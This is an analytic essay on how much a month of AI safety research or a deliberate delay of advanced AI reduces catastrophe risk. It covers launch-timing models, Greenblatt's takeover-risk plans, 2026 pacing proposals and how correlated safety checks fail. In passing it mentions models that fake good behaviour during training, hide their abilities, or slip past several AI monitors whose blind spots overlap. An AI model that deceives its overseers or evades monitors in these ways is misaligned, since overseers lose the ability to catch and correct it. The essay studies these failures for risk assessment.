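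These models, like the related *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), apply the reduction to the hazard rather than to the probability. As in Loury's model, a hazard that adds up to H over the period gives a probability of 1 − exp(−H). If the probability falls from 75% to 40%, H falls from 1.39 to 0.51, so k is about 1. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) uses nearly the same rate, 1.03. Both rates depend on assumptions about how well safety research will work, so the second isn't independent support for the first.

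With the same proportional cut in hazard, the pause would lower a starting risk of 25% to 10.1%, and one of 5% to 1.9%. The distinction between hazard and probability hardly matters when the starting risk is low, but it matters a lot at 75%, where a month of progress at a k of 1 lowers the probability by 2.9 points, compared with 6.0 under the simple formula.

More effort may raise k only modestly. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, quadrupling the share of computing power that goes to safety makes learning 1.5 times as fast.

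### When to stop waiting

If risk keeps falling, a developer could always make a launch safer by waiting another month. But the world faces other dangers in the meantime, such as engineered pandemics and nuclear war, and an aligned superintelligence might protect people from them. Binder modelled this trade-off in 2021. As Bostrom (2026) summarises the result in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the best time to launch is when the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the background hazard.

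Let r be the risk at launch and b the yearly chance of extinction from other causes. The chance that the launch goes well is 1 − r. Waiting raises it by kr a year, a relative gain of kr/(1 − r). Setting this equal to b gives the acceptable risk:

r = b / (b + k)

If AI risk falls by 10% a year and the background risk is 0.1% a year, the acceptable risk at launch is about 1%. Launching at a risk of 5% would be too early, because another year of waiting would raise the chance of success by about 0.5% of its value, while the background risk would lower it by only 0.1%. If the background risk were 1% a year, the acceptable risk would be about 9%.

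*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* argues that delay tends to reduce total existential risk if AI risk is high relative to all other risks combined. Binder's condition also requires AI risk to be falling. If safety research is making no progress, waiting only adds background risk.

The same condition greatly reduces the value of a month of acceleration. If the risk starts at 20%, a developer who followed Binder's rule would wait about 30 years before launching. Bringing safety research forward by a month would let that developer launch a month sooner at the same 1% risk, which saves only a month of background risk. That is worth about 80 microdooms, compared with 1,700 if the developer were going to launch now anyway. If a developer accepts more risk than society should, safety research could even encourage them to launch sooner.

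### Bostrom's calculation for people alive today

In Binder's model, the only outcome that matters is whether humanity survives. Bostrom instead takes a *person-affecting* standpoint, which here means counting only the interests of people who already exist. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure most of what kills them. Bostrom therefore compares launching it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

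Bostrom assumes that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and 1,400 years if it goes well. The 1,400 figure is roughly how long people would live if they always had the death rate of healthy 20-year-olds. Launching superintelligence immediately then raises life expectancy if its chance of killing everyone is below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33%.

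Waiting is often better than launching immediately, because safety research lowers the risk. In Bostrom's basic timing model, the best moment to launch is when the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + k),

where m₀ is the yearly death rate before launch (2.5%) and m₁ is the rate after a successful one (0.07%). This closely resembles Binder's formula, but with ordinary deaths in place of extinction. If risk falls by 10% a year, the acceptable risk is 19% instead of 1%.

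| Yearly fall in risk | Acceptable risk at launch | Best wait if risk starts at 20% | Best wait if risk starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93% | None | None |
| 1% | 69% | None | 14 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 14 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.9 years |

Both very slow and very fast progress therefore favour an early launch. If progress is slow, people die waiting for a small improvement. If it is fast, the launch soon becomes safe enough. The wait is longest at an intermediate rate of progress, which depends on the starting risk.

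Other assumptions change the best waits but not this pattern. When risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the best wait is 9.4 years. It rises to 11.3 years if people value each later year of life 3% less than the one before. It falls to 6.7 years if life after AGI is also twice as good, and is 8.4 years if extra years also matter less to people who already have many.

Bostrom's constant death rate of 2.5% a year overstates deaths during a wait of a few years about threefold. It matches a life expectancy of 40 years, but 170,000 deaths a day is only about 0.8% of the world's population a year. At that lower rate, the acceptable risk in the 10% case falls from 19% to about 6%. The appropriate rate would rise over longer waits as today's population aged.

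Economists who allow for the falling value of extra consumption reach very different limits on acceptable risk. In slides on AI and growth, Jones (2025) finds that measuring wellbeing by the logarithm of consumption, a common choice, would justify a one-time 33% risk of killing everyone. With more risk aversion, the limit drops to 2% or less, but it returns to about 25% if AI halves death rates. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) finds that a planner acting for society should accept an immediate extinction risk of at most 0.28%, even if AI raises economic growth to 30% a year. The acceptable risk therefore depends at least as much on what people value as on how fast safety research advances.

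### Fast and slow phases

Bostrom doubts that safety will improve at a constant rate. Before AGI is available, researchers can study only weaker systems. Once it exists, they can test the actual system and use it to help with the research, which should bring a burst of progress. The easiest improvements then run out. One of Bostrom's eight scenarios has these rates:

| Phase | Length | Yearly fall in risk | Share of remaining risk removed by one month |
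|---|---|---|---|
| Before AGI is available | 5 years | 5% | 0.4% |
| First months with AGI | 0.3 years | 70% | 9.5% |
| Following year | 1 year | 25% | 2.4% |
| Next five years | 5 years | 5% | 0.4% |
| Afterwards | Unlimited | 2% | 0.2% |

A month just after AGI becomes available removes more than 20 times as large a share of the risk as a month before it. If the risk starts at 20%, the best plan in this scenario is to pause for 9.4 months once AGI is available, then launch at a risk of about 9%. If it starts at 50%, the best pause is 1.3 years.

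Bostrom sums up the advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning reach AGI quickly, then be ready to pause before deploying it fully. Reaching AGI quickly can raise the risk of catastrophe. Suppose AGI would normally take 20 years, with risk starting at 20% and falling by 5% a year until then. The best pause after those 20 years is 3.6 months, which leaves a risk of about 5%. If developers could build AGI immediately, the best plan for people alive today would be to do so and pause for 1.3 years. The risk at launch would be about 10%, but there would be almost 19 fewer years of ordinary deaths.

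This trade makes sense only if the developer pauses, and Bostrom acknowledges that competition may make that difficult. The size of the burst is also a guess. If a month with AGI were no more productive than a month before it, there would be no safety reason to hurry towards it.

### What safety tests add

Research can also show how dangerous a system is without making it safer. To model this, Bostrom supposes that AGI arrives with an unknown risk that is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%. Researchers run a new test each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth. A system with a 30% risk, for example, has a 30% chance of failing the test.

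Such tests are good at identifying terrible systems but poor at distinguishing between moderate risks. If a system's risk is equally likely to be 1% or 80%, passing one test lowers the probability that it is 80% from 50% to 17%. If the two possible risks are 10% and 20%, a pass lowers the probability of the higher one only to 47%.

The best policy is then to launch early after good results and wait longer after bad ones. In the scenario with five years before AGI, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 20.2% to 17.3%. In another scenario, it shortens the pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raises the risk from 15.4% to 16.9%, because people launch systems that seem safe sooner. Both changes benefit people alive today by Bostrom's measure, but only the first reduces the risk of catastrophe.

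Unlike a month saved on a safeguard, a month saved on a test is therefore valuable only if the test could change the launch decision and the developer acts on the result, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra.

### Objections to Bostrom's standpoint

Most critics of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* object that it leaves out future generations. In the comments, Oliver Habryka argued that the same reasoning would have told earlier generations to gamble humanity's future on a slim chance of immortality. Bostrom replied that the person-affecting view is only one part of a more complete ethical view, and that governments care far more about existing citizens than about people who might live millennia from now. Habryka answered that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction. This is a strong answer, because even a modest concern for the future changes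 the result.

Another commenter tested this by rerunning the basic model for people willing to give up 10% of their own life expectancy for future generations. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, the wait before launch grows from eight months to 11 years. The risk at launch is then about 6% instead of 19%, and people alive today can still expect about 1,000 years of life.

Jan Kulveit objected that, besides long and pleasant lives, existing people want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Bostrom replied that concern for children favours a later launch but concern for elderly parents favours an earlier one. He said preferences about the end of the world belong in a separate analysis of existential risk, which the paper leaves for future work. That omission is serious for anyone using the model to estimate how much catastrophe risk is acceptable.

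In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom complains that Bostrom never mentions consent, and argues that a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes such a gamble. Haggstrom suspects that readers will treat Bostrom's paper as a case for haste, while Bostrom can say that it only works out what one standpoint implies. Bostrom told Kulveit that people can study the consequences of a choice without settling who should make it, and conceded that others might well misuse the paper this way.

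Several commenters wanted more attention to other ways of keeping people alive, such as better medicine or preserving bodies until doctors can revive them. Bostrom agreed that progress on these would justify waiting longer, but noted that longevity research has been slow and that few people choose preservation. The paper models a sharp fall in death rates after AGI becomes available but before it is launched. In the five-year scenario with a starting risk of 50%, this extends the best pause from 1.3 to 6.3 years, but Bostrom doesn't estimate how likely such a fall is.

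Even the person-affecting view supports far more safety work than the world does now. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing AI risk is justified in most of the cases it considers, even with no value placed on future generations.

### How small thresholds add up

Risk can fall gradually even if each fix works all at once. Suppose 100 separate flaws each contribute 0.2 percentage points to a total risk of 20%, and each stays fully dangerous until someone fixes it. If researchers fix each remaining flaw at a constant hazard rate of 0.5 a year, about 61 will remain after a year, and the risk will be about 12%. Chance will usually shift the number of remaining flaws by about five, which changes the risk by about one percentage point. With thousands of smaller flaws, the risk would follow an exponential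 curve almost exactly.

If a single flaw accounted for all 20 points, the risk would stay at 20% until somebody fixed it, then drop to zero. Because nobody knows in advance when that will happen, the expected risk after a year is still 12%, and an extra month is still worth 0.5 points, the same as with many small flaws. The exponential formula is therefore the constant-hazard version of the sharp-deadline model, multiplied by the amount of risk at stake. With many small flaws, however, the actual result will probably be close to the expected one.

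### When the smooth curve overstates a month

The formula can greatly overstate the value of a month if researchers fix the easy flaws first. Suppose 8 of the 20 points come from ordinary flaws, which research removes at a k of 0.5, and the other 12 come from a problem that nobody is making progress on. A month is then worth 0.33 points today instead of 0.82. After three years, the total risk is 13.8%, with 12 points of it from the hard problem, and a month is worth only 0.07 points. Applying a k of 0.5 to the whole 13.8% would give 0.56 points, almost eight times the correct value.

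Cotton-Barratt's warning about the hardest part of a problem implies that rapid progress so far is weak evidence about the value of the next month.

The curve also overstates the value of a month when all the risk depends on one technique that is almost certain to be late. In the earlier example, where the technique is expected 12 months late and the dates are well known, a month would remove only about 0.01 of the 20 points. If the technique were expected on the deadline, a month would remove about 2.2 points, far more than the smooth formula gives at a k of 0.5.

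## Moving the deadline instead of the research

Postponing the deadline by a month adds as much to a technique's margin as finishing the technique a month sooner. For the technique expected a year late in the earlier example, either change is worth about 520 microdooms.

But a research project usually speeds up one technique, while a later deadline gives every technique more time. Suppose four techniques each remove a separate 5 percentage points of risk. Forecasters expect one on the deadline, one 12 months late, one 60 months late and one 60 months early, with the same uncertainty as before. Speeding up the first by a month reduces risk by about 550 microdooms. Postponing the deadline by a month reduces it by 550 + 520 + 140 + 140, or about 1,350.

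The extra month also comes when the field is larger. In the whole-field example, an extra month's work now adds 125 researcher-years, while a month of delay adds about 180 if the deadline is two years away and 780 if it is ten years away. With a ten-year deadline, a five-day delay adds about as much work as an extra month today.

Delaying advanced AI is usually harder than speeding up research, because a team can speed up its own work without anyone's permission but can't make AI companies wait. Delay also postpones the benefits of advanced AI, which is why the pauses Bostrom finds best are often short.

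### Which months are worth buying

A month of delay adds a full month of research only if researchers can use the time. The study described earlier, for example, needs a model that can hide its abilities, and such a model appears three months before the threshold. If developers pause for a month before building that model, the study and the threshold both come a month later, and researchers still have three months for the work. If developers pause after building it, researchers have four months.

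Developers may also make up lost time. Christiano argued in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that slowing the growth of AI models now leads to faster growth later, because companies will be starting from lower spending and can increase it quickly. He would much rather the first transformative system cost $10 billion to train than $1 billion. If developers make up half of a one-month delay before the deadline, the delay is worth only half a month.

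### The 2022 argument for buying time

Larsen, Wasil and Jimenez made the best-known case for delay in *Instead of technical research, more people should focus on buying time* (2022). They expected AGI in 5–15 years and thought alignment would be hard. They estimated that about 20% of alignment researchers were working to buy time and recommended raising that to 40–60%. Buying time included demonstrating alignment failures in real models, talking to people at AI companies, and building tests that might persuade a company to hold back a dangerous model. One of their examples, an evaluations project led by Beth Barnes, later became METR.

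Their main argument was that a delay helps every safety researcher at once. A commenter turned this into a formula. Suppose you could spend the n months before the deadline on research, or use them to postpone the deadline by m months. If p equally productive people are doing research, buying time is better when

m × p > n.

In the whole-field example, about 2,160 people will be doing research two years from now. One person's 24 months of research are then worth as much as a delay of 24/2,160 months, or about eight hours. For a ten-year deadline, the equivalent delay is about nine hours, because the field's growth almost cancels the extra years of work.

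Even an eight-hour delay may be hard to achieve, because many more people work on capabilities than on safety. Another commenter guessed that there were 300 alignment researchers and 30,000 people advancing capabilities. If one of the 30,000 took a year off, AI might arrive about 18 minutes later. The 300 alignment researchers would do a hundredth of a researcher-year of work in those 18 minutes. By this estimate, someone would have to be 100 times better at slowing AI down than at safety research to justify switching.

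That comparison is too pessimistic if one decision by a company or government can slow thousands of people at once. The case for buying time therefore depends mostly on a small chance of influencing such a decision. Larsen and colleagues roughly estimated that an hour spent buying time would produce 1.5–5 hours of research, adjusted for quality. To achieve that with 300 equally productive researchers, the hour would have to delay AGI by 18 seconds to a minute.

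They also argued that the best alignment researchers might be more than 50–100 times as valuable as the median one. If so, most researchers could do more good by gaining extra time for the best ones than by doing research themselves.

Larsen and colleagues especially wanted extra time just before a company would otherwise deploy a dangerous system. By then, the field would be at its largest, and researchers would know what kind of system they had to align. They would also have AI assistants, which might make a year of alignment research 5–10 times as valuable as a year in 2022. If assistants made the researchers in the whole-field example 5–10 times as productive during one extra month two years from now, that month would raise the chance of success by 1.9–3.6 percentage points instead of 0.39.

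If careful companies slow down now, they lose some of their lead and have less time to pause later, when it matters most. Larsen and colleagues guessed that OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and a few others were more than six months ahead of less careful rivals. Larsen thought the strongest argument against buying time was that it might let one of those rivals build AGI first.

Habryka considered buying time one of the best uses of his own career, but he expected most people who followed the post's advice to make things worse. Telling people how powerful AGI will be often makes them want to help build it, and campaigners may be tempted to exaggerate or lie. Kulveit thought the post had reinvented AI governance without learning what people in that field already knew. He added that anyone the post easily persuaded to leave technical research was probably a poor fit for the most ambitious work of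 this kind.

These objections matter because m can be negative. Suppose a two-year campaign has a 60% chance of postponing the deadline by a day and a 40% chance of bringing it forward by a day. The expected delay is just under five hours, so the campaigner would have done more good as an average researcher. A modest chance of backfiring is therefore enough to remove most of the advantage, although Habryka and Kulveit didn't show that such campaigns usually backfire.

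*The current bottleneck is political will*, a 2026 essay by the head of the think tank CeSIA, revisits the question. It says the sceptical response to the 2022 post was probably reasonable at the time, but argues that the field now does too little advocacy. American AI governance has about 3.6 researchers for every advocate, and the essay recommends closer to equal numbers. About 40 members of Congress have publicly discussed AGI or losing control of AI, up from a handful in early 2023. That shows politicians can become interested, but this interest has not yet delayed a dangerous system.

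### What Greenblatt's plans imply

*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) describes how much time different levels of political will might provide. In Plan A, strong international cooperation gives the world ten years for safety work and a slow, controlled transition. In Plan B, the US government secures a lead of one to three years. In Plan C, the leading AI company uses its own lead of two to nine months for safety work, then hands that work over to AI systems as soon as it can.

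In Plan D, a small internal team, perhaps ten people, tries to reduce the risk with limited computing power and little support from the company's leadership. In Plan E, almost nobody works on reducing the risk. Greenblatt's estimates of takeover risk range from 7% under Plan A to 75% under Plan E, with Plan D at about 45%.

If Plan D's lead time is close to zero, moving from Plan D to Plan A adds about 120 months of lead time and cuts the risk by 38 percentage points, an average of 0.32 points a month. That is about 3,200 microdooms a month, six times the reduction per month in the single-technique example. *The current bottleneck is political will* reports that Greenblatt raised the estimate of risk under Plan A to about 19% in 2026, which lowers the average reduction to 0.22 points a month.

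Early months also reduce risk much more than late ones, which the average doesn't show. If each month removed the same share of the remaining risk, the original estimates would imply a yearly rate of 0.19, and the revised ones 0.09. Both are near the low end of the rates researchers have assumed for the gradual model. At 0.19, the first month would remove 0.69 points and the last 0.11.

None of these figures isolates the effect of an extra month. If the world agreed to wait ten years, it would probably also spend far more on safety, share what it learned, and stop companies from deploying systems that failed tests. Some of those measures would reduce risk even without the extra time.

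Greenblatt's estimates suggest that effort matters a lot. Plans D and E both have very little lead time, yet the risk is 30 points lower under D. If political will alone could cut Plan D's risk from 45% to 20%, the ten years of lead time would account for only the remaining 13 points, or about 0.11 points a month.

The reverse error is also possible, because some work may need a long uninterrupted period. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that Greenblatt and the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, governments pause AI development in the mid-2030s, when AI outperforms top human experts. In a summary for 80,000 Hours, Rodriguez and Cox describe alignment in the scenario as probably solvable, but not in three months. If solving it takes a year from the start of the pause, a three-month pause achieves very little, while the last month of a one-year pause could be decisive.

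Greenblatt recommended concentrating on Plans C and D, which means focusing on what AI companies' staff and leaders do. The head of CeSIA objects that this treats political will as fixed when advocates could increase it. Both may be right about their own options, since an engineer inside an AI company can improve Plan D directly, while someone who knows legislators may do more good by making Plan B more likely.

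### Research that moves both dates

If a safety project finishes one technique *a* months sooner but also moves the deadline *b* months earlier, that technique gains *a* − *b* months of margin and every other technique loses *b*. In the example with four techniques, finishing the technique expected to be a year late one month sooner reduces risk by 520 microdooms, while moving the deadline one month earlier adds 1,350. A project that speeds up that technique therefore reduces risk only if *a* is more than about 2.6 times *b*.

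RLHF is the most disputed case. Christiano guessed that his work at OpenAI hastened powerful AI by a few days, and estimated that it sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent. A 0.3% speedup over four years is about four days. In that case, the work would have had to bring forward a technique like the one in the example by more than ten days.

Christiano thought RLHF's safety benefits were large enough to justify the lost time. Researchers struggle to work on harder alignment problems before building the basic solutions, and without RLHF they couldn't have tested many of their ideas about how it might fail. More ambitious methods also build on RLHF, such as debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a person judge their answers. Christiano expected most of the effective safety work to happen once researchers had systems much closer to being dangerous, so he thought losing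 a few days earlier would matter little.

Habryka thought *b* was far larger. In a reply to Christiano's post, he argued that ChatGPT had started a race between Google and Microsoft and should count as roughly $10 billion of extra investment in capabilities. He attributed most of ChatGPT's success to RLHF, because he saw RLHF as the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, OpenAI's earlier language model.

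Christiano replied that the conversational format and easy public access mattered much more than RLHF, and that training on examples of good dialogue would have had a very similar effect. He argued that people had underestimated language models and would have noticed their mistake at the latest when GPT-4 came out, three and a half months after ChatGPT. He also objected that if every contributing event got as much credit as Habryka gave RLHF, the effects would add up to far more than the total growth in AI investment.

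That last objection is a good reason to doubt the $10 billion figure, but it doesn't show that *b* was only a few days. If ChatGPT's early success brought the deadline forward by even one month, RLHF would have had to bring the safety technique forward by more than two and a half months to compensate, and nobody can observe either shift.

Christiano argued that someone would have developed RLHF anyway. He named John Schulman, whose team built ChatGPT, and said Schulman would "pretty obviously" have done this or something equally good. But if somebody else would have developed the same method a year later, the original work brought forward the method's benefits and harms by at most a year. This makes both *a* and *b* smaller but doesn't show which matters more. Habryka recalled that people who worked on RLHF had defended it as work that might not otherwise have happened.

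Christiano's stronger argument is that companies had other ways to make chatbots commercially useful, while safety researchers needed RLHF itself. That would make *b* small without reducing *a*. The objection he found most compelling was that most of the follow-up research hadn't worked very well on GPT-3. If researchers had to wait for better models anyway, having RLHF early gained them less, which would make *a* smaller.

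### Proposals to slow down in 2026

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Their statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), had 1,134 signatures on 28 July (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and later reached 1,171. The signatories include Amodei, Schulman, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

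They wanted the "option to buy time" rather than a slowdown itself, because competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone and the world lacks the tools to do it together. The option's value depends on how likely people are to use it and how much the delay would help. In the whole-field example with a two-year deadline, a six-month delay would raise the chance of success by 2.3 percentage points. If the tools gave the world a 10% chance of such a delay, they would be worth about 0.23 points, or 115 microdooms.

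On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators working inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and broader measures to pace development. Under the speed limit, companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. Anthropic will start by voluntarily waiting 14 days. According to *AI* (Parekh, 2026), it has also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

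A 14-day wait postpones the next model by less than 14 days, because researchers can keep working with the previous one. Suppose each new model makes research 50% faster than its predecessor did. During the wait, researchers work at two-thirds of the pace the new model would allow, so they lose a third of the 14 days, or about 4.7 days. Over six generations, that adds up to 28 days.

Here is what the measures would be worth in the whole-field example if the deadline is two years away and every developer took part:

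| Measure | Delay | Gain in chance of success (percentage points) | Microdooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, six generations | 28 days | 0.36 | 180 |
| Six-week training delay, once | 42 days | 0.54 | 270 |
| 60-day wait, six generations | 120 days | 1.5 | 770 |
| 90-day wait, six generations | 180 days | 2.3 | 1,150 |

If Anthropic acts alone, it can postpone the deadline only until a rival builds the dangerous system. A company with a two-week lead can delay the deadline by at most two weeks, however long it waits.

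*Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" and that Anthropic is moving more than 100 staff to safety. Two years from now, the field in the example would do about 250 researcher-years of work in six weeks. One hundred people working on safety for those two years would do 200 researcher-years. The transfer could therefore be worth almost as much as the delay, and it doesn't depend on what rivals do.

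Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, called the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where the driver should stop rather than slow to 85. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself* (2026) reports that the wait could grow over time, but Häggström's objection is still sound if researchers need years rather than months. With a two-year deadline, none of the delays in the table would change the outcome in the medium-hard case, where success takes at least 20,000 researcher-years.

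Amodei rejects stopping as infeasible and undesirable. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits will be great, and that companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. The first reason is about lead time, because a pause that lets a less careful developer catch up may not postpone the deadline.

Other critics distrust Amodei as an advocate for pacing. After his first essay on the subject in September, Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asked whether the AI industry should regulate itself and noted that Amodei's own company was winning the race. Karpf agreed that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but objected to who would set the pace. A law that gives this decision to a public regulator would partly answer that objection. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress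 to Regulate AI*, reports that Amodei's proposals have so far met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

Some people oppose early regulation more generally. The policy analyst Dean Ball takes superintelligence fairly seriously, but he worries that hasty rules would commit governments to the wrong approach, and he considers the US government too incompetent and self-serving to be trusted with strong powers. The head of CeSIA attributes the disagreement with Ball mainly to how likely each thinks a catastrophe is. At the rate implied by Greenblatt's original estimates, a month of delay removes about 1.5% of the remaining risk. That is 0.7 percentage points for someone who puts the risk at 45% but only 0.03 for someone who puts it at 2%, while the downsides of waiting are the same for both.

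## When every technique is needed and when one is enough

The earlier calculation assumed that each of the four techniques could remove 5 points of risk, whatever happened to the others. But the value of many techniques depends on which others are available. A monitor that catches an AI system misbehaving does little good if nobody has a reliable way to shut the system down. And if two monitors catch the same behaviour, the world may need only one.

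This difference also appears in the economics of public goods, which benefit everyone whether or not they helped provide them. Economists had usually assumed that the amount of a public good is the sum of what people contribute. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) describes two other rules. Under the weakest-link rule, the smallest contribution sets the amount for everyone, as when each person is responsible for one link of a chain. Under the best-shot rule, the largest contribution sets it, as when many people try for a single prize that would benefit the whole community.

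A set of safety techniques has a *weakest-link structure* if it succeeds only when every technique is ready on time. The outcome then depends on which technique finishes last, as in a critical-path network. A set has a *best-shot structure* if it succeeds when at least one technique is ready on time, so the outcome depends on which finishes first.

Suppose three techniques have independent chances of being on time. Two have an 80% chance each, and extra work raises the third's chance by 10 percentage points. If the world needs all three (the weakest-link case), the extra work matters only when the other two are both on time, so it raises the chance of success by 10 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 6.4 points. If one is enough (the best-shot case), the extra work matters only when the other two are both late, so the gain is 10 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.4 points.

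| Chance that each of the others is on time | Gain if all three are needed (points) | Gain if one is enough (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 6.4 | 0.4 |
| 50% | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 20% | 0.4 | 6.4 |

A funder who knows every date but mistakes the structure could therefore misjudge the value of the same work by a factor of 16.

### Which technique to speed up

In the basic deadline model's example, a month added 1.11 points to the chance of a technique expected on the deadline, but only 0.28 to one expected five years early or late. Here is what that month is worth if those three techniques form a set and their margins are independent:

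| Technique expected | Chance of being on time | Gain for the set if all are needed (points) | Gain for the set if one is enough (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 months late | 5% | 0.13 | 0.007 |
| On the deadline | 50% | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 60 months early | 95% | 0.007 | 0.13 |

When the world needs all three techniques, the best one to accelerate is the one that would arrive last, because the other two are useless without it. This is true even though a month of acceleration does four times as much for the middle technique on its own.

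When one technique is enough, it is best to speed up the one that will probably be ready in time anyway. A month spent on either of the other two matters only if this early technique is late, which has a 5% chance of happening. A month spent on the early technique matters if it would otherwise be slightly late and the other two are also late. There is a 48% chance that both of the others are late.

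For someone who thinks the two structures are equally likely, a month of acceleration is worth 0.07 points on the early or the late technique and 0.05 points on the middle one. These comparisons assume that speeding up any technique by a month takes the same resources. If one essential technique has almost no chance of being ready by the deadline, speeding up the others achieves almost nothing, and postponing the deadline or finding a substitute may be the only useful options.

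### Techniques that are late together

The margins can't be independent, because all three techniques face the same deadline. With standard deviations of 30 months for each finish date and 20 months for the deadline, any two margins have a correlation of 400/1,300, or about 0.31.

If forecasters expect each of the three techniques to arrive right at the deadline, this correlation helps when every technique is needed, because it raises the chance that all are on time from 12.5% to 20%. It hurts when one is enough, because it lowers the chance that at least one is on time from 87.5% to 80%.

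A month saved on one of the three techniques becomes slightly more valuable in both cases, rising from 0.28 to 0.32 points, because the other two are now more likely to be both on time or both late, which is when the month can matter.

### Techniques that fail together

Defences can also fail for a shared reason after they are ready. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten techniques that each have a 10% chance of failing, where only one needs to work. The chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion if the failures are independent, but 10% if the techniques always fail together.

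A small shared weakness can dominate the result. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), a paper on protecting the underground experiments at the Large Hadron Collider, separates the chance q of a common cause that defeats two barriers from the chances q₁ and q₂ that each fails on its own:

chance that both fail = q + (1 − q) × q₁ × q₂

If each of two barriers fails on its own 5% of the time, and a common cause defeats both 1% of the time, the chance that both fail is about 1.25%, five times what it would be if the failures were independent. Improving one barrier's own failure rate from 5% to 4% lowers the total by only 0.05 percentage points, while halving the common cause lowers it by 0.5. Engineers reduce common-cause failures by building barriers that use different technologies, measure different things and run on different power sources.

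Separate teams aren't enough to make defences independent, because some cases are hard for everyone. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) applies this result, due to Eckhardt and Lee, to AI systems that write and test software. Suppose two checks never miss an easy case but each misses 20% of hard ones, and half of all cases are hard. Each check misses 10% of all cases, so if their misses were independent, both would miss the same 1%. In fact, both miss 4% of the hard cases, which is 2% of all cases. If the cases that were hard for one check were easy for the other, they would never miss the same case, so deliberately different designs can do better than independent ones.

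Recent measurements suggest that AI systems share many blind spots. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on a set of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, whereas random guessing would have produced 33%. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies built them.

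*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve, and that models judging other models' answers favour models similar to themselves. If this trend continues, AI monitors from several companies will provide fewer independent chances to catch a mistake than their number suggests.

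Multiple-choice errors are only indirect evidence about safety techniques. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) more directly tested combinations of checks on agents' actions. Two AI checks together missed 5.2% of dangerous actions, compared with the 1.1% expected if their errors were independent. A fixed set of rules plus one AI check missed 1.3%, close to the rate expected under independence. None of these studies tested a model deliberately trying to get past several defences at once, which could make failures coincide more often.

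Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques against seven conditions that might defeat them, such as a sudden jump in capabilities or a model that learns early in training to fake good behaviour. The cheapest techniques, including RLHF, share almost all their weaknesses because they train models in the same way. Debate and methods that read and alter a model's internal representations together cover every condition except the risk that a model generalises dangerously from its safety training.

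The comparison rests on the two researchers' judgement and is inconsistent in places. For example, they list a technique called iterated amplification as not vulnerable to deception in their summary table, but write in the text that it may be. Their advice to favour techniques with unusual weaknesses is still sound. Suppose an AI monitor misses 10% of dangerous actions. Adding a second AI monitor that misses half of those leaves 5% undetected. Adding a much cruder check that misses 30% of dangerous actions, independently of the first monitor, leaves 3%.

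People can provide such a check too. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) describes a human researcher who spots 80% of hazards and an AI assistant that spots 70%. If their errors are independent, together they miss 6%. If the AI spots only hazards the person would have spotted anyway, it adds nothing. A person who reads the AI's verdict before forming an opinion is no longer an independent check.

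### Partial substitutes and layers

Most sets of techniques fall between Hirshleifer's extremes. In *Weak Links, Good Shots* (2007), the economists Cornes and Hartley studied "weaker-link" goods, for which the smallest contributions matter most but the others still count, and "better-shot" goods, for which the largest matter most.

Suppose three techniques together remove 5 points of risk. The table shows how much risk one or two of them might remove, and what it is worth to add 10 points to one technique's chance of being on time:

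| Structure | Risk removed by one / two / three techniques (points) | Microdooms if the others are at 80% | Microdooms if the others are at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest-link | 0 / 0 / 5 | 3,200 | 200 |
| Weaker-link | 0.5 / 2 / 5 | 2,420 | 920 |
| Separate shares | 1.7 / 3.3 / 5 | 1,670 | 1,670 |
| Better-shot | 3 / 4.5 / 5 | 920 | 2,420 |
| Best-shot | 5 / 5 / 5 | 200 | 3,200 |

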